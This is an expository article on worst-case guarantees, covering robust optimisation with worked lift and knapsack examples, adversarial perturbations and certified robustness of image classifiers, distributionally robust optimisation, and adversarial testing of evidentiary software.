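# Worst-case guarantees in machine learning: robust optimisation, adversarial perturbation and the testing of evidentiary software

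## What a worst-case guarantee says

A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a decision or prediction stays acceptable for every case in a stated set. Engineers and statisticians use such guarantees when good average performance is not enough, because a single bad case can do more harm than many good cases do benefit. Most of the mathematics comes from robust optimisation, the branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that remain acceptable when the data behind them are wrong. Machine-learning researchers adopted it to study models that fail on slightly altered inputs. Legal scholars and computer scientists have since proposed applying the same reasoning to software whose output prosecutors offer as evidence.

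Suppose a traveller has 60 minutes to reach an airport. The trip by road takes 35 minutes on nine days in ten and 95 minutes on the other day, when the motorway is jammed, so it averages 41 minutes. The train takes between 50 and 55 minutes every day. The road is faster on average, but only the train arrives in time on every day. This guarantee depends on which days are included. If strike days are added, it no longer holds, even though the timetable is unchanged.

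The same contrast appeared in image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training images and misread 1.64% of new ones. The researchers then added random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network still made no errors. Next they searched, image by image, for the smallest change that would alter the answer. Changes averaging about 0.058 per pixel, little more than half the size of the noise, made the network misread every image. The failure rate was 100% by design, because the search continued until each image failed, but the small size of the changes surprised people. Random noise had missed these failures because only a tiny share of the possible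 small changes to an image cause them.

Large language models show a related gap on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy but that some earlier model had got wrong, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if all sixteen answers were right (four tries on each of four variants), those five averaged 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every try. The stricter score is still based on a sample of sixteen answers per family, and it does not cover any other variant of the question.

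### Loss, margin and perturbation set

A model here is a function whose parameters $\theta$ are numbers set by training. Given an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its classification margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If an image of a 7 scores 4.1 for "7" and 3.2 for the runner-up "1", the margin is 0.9. The margin measures a difference in scores, so even a large margin can vanish under a tiny change to the input if the scores respond steeply to that change.

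Bounding the change requires a measure of its size. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each number in the input, and a norm turns that list into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. For a two-pixel image whose pixels change by 3 and 4, the norms are 4, 5 and 7. A norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every change of size at most $\epsilon$. *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), notes that with two pixels the ball is a square for ℓ∞, a circle for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1. The perturbation set is the set of inputs around one original that the guarantee must cover. In most of the literature, it is a norm ball centred on that original.

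The choice of norm determines which changes a guarantee covers. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, has two tracks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. One uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the other an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ ball allows all of them to change at once, each by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. Changing every number by the full 8 steps gives a straight-line (ℓ2) length of about 1.74, which is outside the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 ball allows a single number to change by 127 steps, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes. Neither ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one is not a guarantee for the other.

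Both balls stand in for the set of all images that a person would take for the same picture, which is harder to define. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose the ℓ∞ ball for that reason and left richer notions of similarity to future work.

### The min-max problem

With a loss and a set in hand, the search for a robust decision takes a compact form:

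$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u \in U}\ L(\theta, u)$$

The problem is to choose the parameters $\theta$ so that the largest loss over all cases $u$ in the uncertainty set $U$ is as small as possible. For the traveller, $\theta$ is the route, $u$ is the day and the loss is the journey time in minutes. The longest trip by road is 95 minutes and the longest by train is 55, so the traveller takes the train. The choice comes first, and the worst case is the worst for that choice. A traveller who could see the traffic before choosing a route would face a different and easier problem.

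The maximum is there because a loss stays below a threshold for every $u$ in $U$ exactly when the largest loss does. One maximisation therefore replaces a possibly infinite list of requirements. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) puts the requirement into the constraints instead. The problem there is to minimise an objective subject to conditions $f_i(x, u_i) \le 0$ that must hold for all $u_i$ in a set $U_i$, where $x$ is now the decision. This is called the robust counterpart of the original problem. Robust optimisation needs only the set of uncertain values, whereas stochastic optimisation, the older approach, starts from a probability distribution over them.

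Mądry and colleagues wrote the version that most work on classifiers now uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that inputs and labels come from, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, finding the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation, choosing the parameters that make the average of these worst losses smallest. If the inner maximum for an input is small enough, no allowed change can make the model misclassify that input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, anything below about 0.69 is small enough. The correct class then has more than half the probability,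 so no other class can be more likely.

This formula takes the worst case over changes to each input but averages over the inputs themselves. A model can therefore do well on it and still have some inputs that it will misclassify after almost any small change. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, all close to a boundary between classes, and trained a model by the min-max method. Changes within the allowed 8/255 then restored the true label on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, while the standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. The experiment shows that a model can have a respectable average and still be very weak on some inputs, but it gives no estimate of how many weak spots a normal model has, because the planted images were made to be unusual.

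### Three parts, and three strengths of evidence

A worst-case guarantee has to specify what may vary and how far, what must hold throughout, and how strong the evidence is that it does hold. A typical claim, which Jung and Szyller use as an illustration, is 90% robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 4/255$ under the ℓ∞ norm. Each pixel value may vary by up to 4 steps in 255, and the label must stay correct. The claim omits the evidence, so a reader has to find out whether the 90% comes from failed attacks or from proofs.

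Even a guarantee backed by strong evidence is limited if it covers only a small set of perturbations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that randomised smoothing, a method that gives provable guarantees by adding noise, has this weakness because the radius it can certify is typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

The weakest evidence of robustness is that no attack succeeded. An attack is an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example, an input that the model misclassifies even though it classified the original correctly. Researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. On the ℓ∞ track for CIFAR-10, the robust models in *VanillaBench* correctly classify 82% to 94% of unaltered images, and 27% to 64%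 under AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks.

Such a score is not a guarantee, because the search for the worst input is never complete. Even if an attacker considers only the largest allowed change, up or down, to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, there are $2^{3072}$ candidates, a number with 925 digits. Attacks therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, take a step in that direction and repeat. This process can stop at a local maximum when the loss is higher elsewhere in the set, and Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst input.

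A defence can also make gradient-based attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were useless to an attacker. Attacks built to work around those gradients could still find adversarial examples. Researchers learned to test each defence with attacks designed for it, but that was not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to evaluate them this way.

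Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every case. Li and colleagues describe the task as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. A verifier need not find that minimum exactly. If it can show that the margin never falls below some positive number, no perturbation in the set can change the model's answer, even one found by a future attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that come with such a proof. When a proof attempt fails, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too crude to show that the input is safe.

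Attacks thus give an upper bound on the share of images that are robust, and proofs give a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes accordingly that accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, a model keeps the right answer on 60 under attack, and a verifier proves 45 of them safe. The true number of robust images is between 45 and 60, because the 15 that survived the attack but were not proved safe could be robust or not. As Jung and Szyller observe, a counterexample also affects the two figures differently. One more adversarial example barely weakens the claim of 60%, which already allows for failures, but a single one inside a certified radius refutes the certificate.

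A claim that holds with a stated probability falls between these two. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a verifier that uses random sampling must withhold its certificate with a probability of, say, 99.9% if an adversarial example exists. This probability is over the verifier's random draws, so it does not mean that 99.9% of the allowed changes are harmless or that 99.9% of attackers will fail. In a test on 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten, and each genuine certificate covers the whole perturbation set. Robust optimisation also attaches probabilities to solutions, but there the randomness is usually in the uncertain data, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about how those data vary.

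### Origins, and two meanings of "adversarial"

Between 1939 and 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. (With losses instead of payoffs, the same rule is called minimax.) In 1973 Allen Soyster applied the idea to linear programs, which minimise a linear function under linear constraints, and guarded against all the uncertain coefficients taking their worst values at once. Bertsimas and colleagues credit the surge of interest in robust optimisation to work by Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and Laurent El Ghaoui in the late 1990s, and to faster algorithms and computers. The term "adversarial examples" dates from the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, but the phenomenon is older. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to histories that start the field in 2014, and point to earlier attacks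 of the same kind on linear spam filters. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues connected robust optimisation with adversarial examples and traced their formula back to Wald.

Computer scientists and lawyers use the word "adversarial" differently. In computer science it describes how an input is chosen. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The adversary need not be an enemy, and is often an optimisation routine on the researcher's own computer. In law the word describes a way of running a trial. American prosecutors build the case for guilt, defence counsel have a duty to probe it for flaws, and a judge or jury decides between them.

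*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) connects the two senses by letting the defence choose the test populations and requiring the software to pass on every one. The adversary is then the defence lawyer, and the rules of evidence limit the lawyer to tests relevant to the case. This limit rules out absurd worst cases, roughly as $\epsilon$ does by restricting how much an image can be changed.

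## Uncertainty sets and how the worst case is computed

Suppose a goods lift has to carry ten crates, each labelled 10 kg, but any crate may be up to 1 kg lighter or heavier than labelled. The labelled weights total 100 kg. The uncertainty set specifies which combinations of errors the lift has to withstand, and this determines how much more than 100 kg it must be able to carry.

In symbols, the requirement is $a^\top x \le b$, where $a$ holds the ten weights, $b$ is the capacity, and $x$ holds the ten decisions, each equal to 1 because every crate goes on the lift. A robust plan must satisfy this requirement for every $a$ in the set $U$. As before, one constraint on the maximum, $\max_{a \in U} a^\top x \le b$, replaces this infinite list of constraints. This helps only if the maximum has a workable formula in $x$, because optimisation software has to choose $x$ at the same time.

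To find one, split each weight into its nominal value $\bar a_j = 10$ and an error $\hat a_j z_j$, where $\hat a_j = 1$ is the largest error and $z_j$ is the fraction of it that occurs. Then

$$\max_{a \in U} a^\top x \;=\; \bar a^\top x + \max_{z \in Z} \sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad w_j = \hat a_j x_j .$$

In this example, the nominal part is 100 and every $w_j$ is 1. The choice of set affects only the second part, the margin for error.

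### Norm balls and the dual-norm identity

When the errors fill a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the maximum has a closed form:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_* , \qquad \text{where } \lVert w \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert u \rVert \le 1} w^\top u .$$

The quantity $\lVert w \rVert_*$ is the dual norm of $w$. The proof is that every $\delta$ in the ball is $\varepsilon$ times some $u$ of size at most 1, so $\varepsilon$ comes out as a factor. We then only need to compute the dual norm for each ball.

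In an ℓ∞ ball, each entry of $\delta$ can vary independently between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. $w^\top \delta$ is largest when every $\delta_j$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_j$. The maximum is $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. In an ℓ2 ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w^\top \delta \le \lVert w \rVert_2 \lVert \delta \rVert_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points in the direction of $w$. The maximum is therefore $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In an ℓ1 ball, the absolute changes can add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and the worst case puts all of the change on the entry with the largest $|w_j|$, which gives $\varepsilon \max_j |w_j|$. For $w = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the three maxima are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The same formulas apply to a linear classifier, because its score changes by exactly $w^\top \delta$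 when its input changes by $\delta$.

Soyster's method uses the box set, which for the lift lets each crate's weight be off by up to 1 kg independently of the others. In the worst case all ten crates weigh 11 kg, so the lift must carry 110 kg. The box set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, so the margin is the ℓ1 norm of $w$, which is 10. If decisions can be negative, the formula contains absolute values $|x_j|$, but replacing each with an extra variable $y_j$, where $-y_j \le x_j \le y_j$, keeps a linear program linear.

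The ellipsoidal set limits the straight-line length of the error vector to a radius $\Omega$. With $\Omega = 2$ the margin is $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$, so the lift must carry about 106.3 kg, and in the worst case every crate is 0.63 kg too heavy. The set excludes ten crates at 11 kg, whose error vector has length 3.16, but includes a single crate that is 2 kg too heavy, which the box excludes. The ellipsoid is a ball here because all the crates have the same range. Modellers stretch and tilt it when the errors differ in size or are correlated. The square root in the formula turns a linear program into a second-order cone program, in which linear expressions bound straight-line lengths. Standard software solves these programs quickly, even with many thousands of variables.

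### Budgets, polyhedra and duality

The ten crates are unlikely to all be at their maximum weight. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, uses this idea by letting at most $\Gamma$ coefficients of a constraint move from their nominal values, where $\Gamma$ is called the budget of uncertainty. In the worst case, the coefficients with the $\Gamma$ largest values of $|w_j|$ move, so a budget of 6 gives a margin of 6 kg and a protected total of 106 kg.

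Writing this out as constraints is harder than it looks, because the largest values depend on $x$. There are 210 ways to choose six crates from ten, and for problems of realistic size the number is astronomical. Linear programming duality avoids the list. Every linear maximisation has a partner, its dual, which is a minimisation. Any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the maximum, and the best such bound equals it. For the budget set, the pair is

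$$\max_{0 \le z_j \le 1,\ \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma}\ \sum_j |w_j| z_j \;=\; \min_{t,\,p \ge 0}\ \Big\{ \Gamma t + \sum_j p_j \;:\; t + p_j \ge |w_j| \text{ for all } j \Big\}.$$

The upper bound holds because, for any allowed $z$, $\sum_j |w_j| z_j \le \sum_j (t + p_j) z_j \le \Gamma t + \sum_j p_j$. In the lift example, setting $t = 1$ and every $p_j = 0$ gives a bound of 6, so no allowed combination of errors adds more than 6 kg. Setting $t = 0$ and every $p_j = 1$ gives 10, a valid but loose bound.

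The minimum then drops out. The constraint holds if the smallest bound is within the capacity, and for that it is enough that some bound is. So $t$ and $p$ become extra variables alongside $x$:

$$\bar a^\top x + \Gamma t + \sum_j p_j \le b, \qquad t + p_j \ge \hat a_j |x_j|, \qquad t, p_j \ge 0 .$$

A short set of linear constraints replaces the infinite list, and solving them gives both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe.

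*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) presents this as a general method with three steps: maximise over the set, replace the maximum with its dual minimisation problem, and drop the minimisation. The method works for any polyhedral set, meaning a bounded set $\{a : Da \le q\}$ defined by linear inequalities on the data. The constraint $a^\top x \le b$ holds throughout such a set exactly when some $p \ge 0$ satisfies $D^\top p = x$ and $q^\top p \le b$. Suppose the crates stand on two pallets of five, and a weighbridge has shown that the five crates on each pallet weigh at most 52 kg in total. Each of these limits gives a row of $D$. Setting the entries of $p$ to 1 for those two rows and 0 for all others gives $D^\top p = x$, and the bound $q^\top p$ is 52 + 52 = 104 kg.

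| Set | What may vary | Margin over the nominal total | Problem class | Protected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | every crate, by up to 1 kg | $\lVert w \rVert_1$ | linear program | 110 kg |
| Ellipsoid, $\Omega = 2$ | errors of total length up to $\Omega$ | $\Omega \lVert w \rVert_2$ | second-order cone program | 106.3 kg |
| Budget, $\Gamma = 6$ | at most $\Gamma$ crates, by up to 1 kg | the $\Gamma$ largest $w_j$ | linear program | 106 kg |
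| Polyhedron, two pallets | as the box, with at most 52 kg per pallet | from the dual | linear program | 104 kg |

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give the general result for linear programs. If linear, second-order cone or semidefinite inequalities describe the set, the robust counterpart is a problem of the same class as those inequalities, and its size grows only polynomially. (Semidefinite programs extend linear ones by requiring a matrix of variables to have no negative eigenvalues.)

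### How often the data fall outside

A lift rated at 106.3 kg will fail for some weights that the labels allow. Bertsimas and colleagues collect bounds on the probability of such a violation when the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. The probability is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ for a constraint protected by an ellipsoid of radius $\Omega$, and at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$ for one protected by a budget $\Gamma$ over $n$ uncertain coefficients. In the example, these bounds are $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.165$.

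The bounds exist because independent errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. Larger problems therefore need protection against a smaller share of their coefficients. Reducing the budget bound to 1% requires $\Gamma$ to be about $3\sqrt{n}$, which is nearly all of ten coefficients but only 303 of ten thousand.

Because the bounds hold for every symmetric distribution, they are loose for most of them. Suppose each crate weighs either 9 kg or 11 kg with equal probability. The total exceeds 106 kg only if at least nine of the ten crates weigh 11 kg, which has a probability of 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

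Independence matters far more, because if one faulty scale weighed all the crates, they might all be heavy or all be light, and the load would reach 110 kg half the time. A cautious modeller who knows only the means and covariances can use a weaker bound that Bertsimas and colleagues also give. With an ellipsoid whose radius is $\Delta$ standard deviations, the probability of violating the constraint is at most $1/(1+\Delta^2)$, so a radius of two standard deviations guarantees only an 80% chance that the constraint holds.

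A modeller can also impose the probability directly with a chance constraint, which requires a constraint to hold with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, explain why chance constraints are hard to handle. Even checking one candidate plan means integrating over many dimensions, and the acceptable plans often form a non-convex region, so the midpoint between two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all instances in polynomial time. A single linear constraint with Gaussian errors is an exception, because the chance constraint is then equivalent to ellipsoidal protection with a radius from the normal table, such as 1.64 standard deviations for 95%. With 100 constraints and a 5% limit on the chance that any of them fails, a modeller can allow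 each a 0.05% chance of failure, which is safe but usually stricter than necessary.

### What protection costs

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested whether solutions need protection against uncertain data, and how much that protection worsens the objective value. They used 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. They treated coefficients in equality constraints as exact, along with simple fractions, which probably describe the structure of the problem. They treated untidy numbers such as −8.598819 as uncertain because these looked like measurements. They then computed each problem's nominal solution, which is optimal for the original data, and changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint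 by more than 50% of its right-hand side.

The box formula shows how a small data error can cause a large constraint violation. One constraint in the PILOT4 problem requires a sum to be at least 23.4, and errors of 0.01% can make the nominal solution miss by 450% of that, about 105. The worst-case shift is 0.0001 times the sum of the absolute values of the uncertain terms, so those absolute values must add up to at least a million. The nominal solution reaches 23.4 by balancing huge positive and negative terms, so a tiny percentage error in any of them can change the total substantially. An optimiser tends to produce such solutions because it treats every digit of the data as exact.

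Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that protecting solutions against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1%. This is good evidence about small measurement errors, but it does not show that protecting against errors of 10% or 20% would have as little effect on the objective.

Bertsimas and Sim used larger errors in their knapsack experiment. The task was to choose from 200 items to maximise total value within a weight limit of 4,000, when each weight could differ from its nominal figure by up to 10%. Ignoring the uncertainty gave a value of 5,592, but a plan that fills the knapsack to its nominal limit is overweight about half the time. Full box protection lowered the value by 5.5%, to 5,283. A budget of about 37 items lowered it by only 1.54% and kept the probability of excess weight below 0.57%, according to a sharper bound in the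 same paper (the simple exponential bound gives 3.4%). So most of the value lost under full box protection came from guarding against combinations of errors that almost never occur if the errors are independent.

A robust design sometimes looks much worse than the nominal one because the nominal figure was never attainable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna of 40 rings, choosing the weight of each ring to suppress signals from unwanted directions. With exact weights, the nominal design let through unwanted signals at a level of 0.018, on a scale where the wanted signal is about 1. With random errors of 0.1% in the weights, the level in 100 trials ranged from 97 to 536. The ellipsoidal design had a level of 0.065 and the box design 0.110, and both stayed close to those levels even with errors of 2%. The ellipsoidal level is more than three times the nominal one, but nobody could have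 built the nominal antenna accurately enough to get 0.018.

Robust solutions also compare well with those of stochastic optimisation. Bertsimas and colleagues divided money among ten assets using 300 past monthly returns, aiming for a high expected return and a low chance of loss. On those returns, the exact stochastic solutions had a chance of loss at most 2 or 3 percentage points lower than the better robust ones. Solving eight stochastic problems took about 5.2 hours, while 600 robust ones took under ten minutes. After random changes of up to 2% in the returns, one of the robust approaches always did better than the stochastic solution. This result came from a single random trial, though the survey calls it typical.

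Several plans can have the same worst-case value but perform differently in other scenarios, so a solver that optimises only the worst case may return a plan that performs needlessly badly in the others. Gorissen and colleagues describe a simple remedy, proposed by Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis in 2014, which is to solve the problem a second time, optimising for a typical scenario while keeping the worst-case value unchanged.

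### Sets built from data

In the examples so far the modeller simply declares how far each number can move. Where records of past errors exist, they can determine the set. Wang, Van Parys and Stellato (2023), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, review several ways of doing this. The most direct is to estimate from the data a region that contains, say, 95% of outcomes. Another starts from a hypothesis test, which keeps every probability distribution that the data do not reject. The modeller then shapes the set so that a protected decision rarely violates its constraint under any distribution that remains. (Those distributions form an ambiguity set, the subject of the next section.)

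Conformal prediction requires no model of the distribution. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, use it to put a set around the forecast of any predictor, including a black-box neural network. Suppose a grocer has 99 past forecasts that were not used to train the predictor. The grocer gives each forecast a score, a number measuring its error, and sorts the scores. The 95th smallest becomes the threshold, and the set for tomorrow contains every outcome that would score no higher. If tomorrow is exchangeable with the past days, meaning that their order carries no information, tomorrow's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is within the threshold with probability at least 95%. A plan that satisfies its constraints over the whole set then satisfies them tomorrow with at least that probability. The choice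 of score determines the set's shape. The largest error over all products gives a box, the straight-line length of the error vector gives an ellipsoid, and a weighted sum of errors gives a budget set. A 95% set requires at least 19 past forecasts, because with fewer it is unbounded.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of past data and over circumstances. With 99 independently drawn scores, the grocer's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across those sets of data. Coverage can also differ between circumstances. If one day in ten is a holiday, an uncertainty set that always covers ordinary days but covers only half the holidays still reaches 95%. Zhao and colleagues note that no useful method can guarantee 95% in every circumstance without further assumptions about the data. If customers' habits shift, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer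 holds.

Coverage is also a poor guide to the cost of the resulting decision. Zhao and colleagues bound the gap between the robust plan's guaranteed cost and the cost of the best plan chosen in hindsight. Under convexity and some technical conditions, whenever the outcome lies in the set, the gap is at most twice the threshold multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the costs and constraints are to forecast errors. A better forecast tightens this bound by lowering the threshold, and a better-shaped set does so by lowering the sensitivity.

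In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) learn the shape of the uncertainty set. Their method adjusts the faces of a polyhedron to minimise the worst-case cost of the resulting decisions, then sets its size by conformal calibration on fresh data. In their tests, coverage stayed close to the intended 90%. When they reused the same data for shape and size, coverage could fall below the target, because the polyhedron had been fitted to those particular errors. Smaller sets did not reliably lead to lower-cost decisions, because size in some directions does not affect the worst case. In the lift example, a set can extend a long way in directions where one crate's excess offsets another's shortfall and leaves the total unchanged. They also compared their method with one based on *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (2025),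 which picks the best of a finite list of candidate sets. A longer list could reduce the loss from imperfect decisions, but choosing from a list remained less flexible than learning the shape.

Wang and colleagues go further and drop the coverage requirement, which is sufficient for a reliable decision but not necessary. The crates that weigh 9 kg or 11 kg are an extreme case. All ten always differ from their labels by 1 kg, so the true weights are never inside the budget set, which allows only six such errors, or inside the ellipsoid of radius 2. Both sets have zero coverage, yet a lift chosen using either set is strong enough about 98.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore tune the set for both average and worst-case cost, and limit constraint violations directly. They require the average of, say, the worst 5% of constraint values to be at most zero, which implies that the constraint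 holds at least 95% of the time.

However an uncertainty set is chosen, robust optimisation gives no guarantee for outcomes outside it. Zhao and colleagues offer an alternative that covers every outcome. The manager sets an acceptable cost $\tau$, and the solver looks for the plan with the smallest $k$ such that the cost never exceeds $\tau$ by more than $k$ times the forecast-error score. The protection then weakens gradually as the forecast gets worse.

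### Decisions that can wait

All the plans so far are fixed before anyone learns the true data. Often some decisions can wait, and making them early is wasteful. Suppose a bakery supplies two shops. Each may need up to 100 loaves, but together they never need more than 110. If the bakery must fix both deliveries in advance, it must send each shop 100 loaves, 200 in all. The combined limit of 110 doesn't help, because a robust plan must satisfy each constraint in that constraint's own worst case. If the bakery can wait for the orders, 110 loaves are enough.

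The waiting decision is then a function of the data, and finding the best function is in general intractable. Gorissen and colleagues recommend restricting it to an affine rule, $y(\zeta) = y^0 + Q\zeta$, which is a constant plus a linear function of the revealed data $\zeta$. The solver sets $y^0$ and $Q$ in advance, and the duality recipe still applies as long as the coefficients that multiply the waiting decision are certain. For the bakery, the rule "send each shop what it ordered" is affine, so the restriction does not worsen the solution, but in other problems it can. Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal showed in 2012 that for one class of two-stage problems with $m$ constraints, the best affine rule can be worse than the best rule of any kind by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$, although in numerical tests affine rules usually come close to the optimum. A simpler option is to re-solve an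 ordinary robust problem each time new data arrive, which Gorissen and colleagues note sometimes gives better results.

### When the worst case is too hard to compute

The duality recipe relies on the constraint being linear in the errors. A linear function over a box is easy to maximise because each error can be set to its own limit regardless of the others. A convex quadratic function also reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, but the errors interact, and a box in 100 dimensions has about $10^{30}$ corners. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the robust counterpart of a quadratic constraint is NP-hard for polyhedral sets and intersections of ellipsoids. For a single ellipsoid, the S-lemma turns the robust counterpart into a semidefinite program. Robust semidefinite programs are NP-hard in general, even for one ellipsoid.

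Having more scenarios does not necessarily make a robust problem harder to solve. Choosing a route through a network to minimise its longest travel time across two traffic scenarios is NP-hard. If instead each of $n$ roads has its own range of delays and at most $\Gamma$ of them are slow, there are far more scenarios, but Bertsimas and Sim find the best route by solving at most $n + 1$ ordinary shortest-path problems.

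Ben-Tal and Nemirovski handle hard cases with a safe approximation, an easier problem whose solutions are all robust but which may exclude some robust plans. They measure its excess caution by the factor by which the uncertainty set would have to grow to guarantee that every excluded plan is not robust. This factor is at most $\pi/2$, about 1.57, for quadratic constraints over a box, and below 6.1 for intersections of ellipsoids, even in very large problems. A factor of 1.57 is easy to accept because people seldom know the size of their errors to within 50%. Verifiers for neural networks also use safe approximations, since the networks' scores are not convex functions of their inputs.

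Gorissen and colleagues also describe a method that needs no reformulation. The solver first finds the best plan for the nominal data alone. A second routine then searches the set for the scenario in which this plan violates the constraint most, and the solver adds that scenario and solves the problem again. These steps repeat until the search finds no violation, which often takes only a few rounds. The final plan is guaranteed to be robust only if the search is exact. A routine that can miss violations may stop too early. A modeller who knows the distribution of the data can instead impose the constraint on a large random sample of scenarios. With enough samples, violations are provably rare under that distribution, but the plan may still violate the constraint at some points of the set.

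## Worst cases over probability distributions

The uncertainty sets in the last section contain values, such as the weights of ten crates. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same reasoning to probabilities. A lift operator may know that loads vary and still be unsure how often heavy ones occur. The set then contains probability distributions, and the problem is

$$\min_{x}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x, Z)].$$

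Here $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain data, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ the ambiguity set. The decision comes first. An adversary then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ that makes the expected loss largest. (The symbol "sup" covers cases where the adversary can only approach the maximum.)

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann place this problem between two older ones. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution on some set of values, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst value, which gives the robust optimisation described in the last section. They credit the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

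DRO is usually used because a distribution estimated from data contains errors, and optimisation favours decisions that look good because of those errors. The standard estimate is the empirical distribution, which gives each of $N$ past observations probability $1/N$. A decision optimal for this distribution tends to do worse on new data because it is partly fitted to chance features of the sample.

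### Fixing moments, reweighting data, moving data

A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean, or a given mean and covariance. Suppose a delay is never negative and averages 10 minutes. The probability of a delay of 40 minutes or more is then at most 25%. A distribution with a 75% chance of no delay and a 25% chance of a 40-minute delay reaches this bound. The dual problem is to find a simple function that is never below the loss and whose expectation follows from the known moments. Here the loss is 1 if the delay $z$ is at least 40 minutes and 0 otherwise. The line $z/40$ is never below this loss, and its expectation is $10/40$, or 25%.

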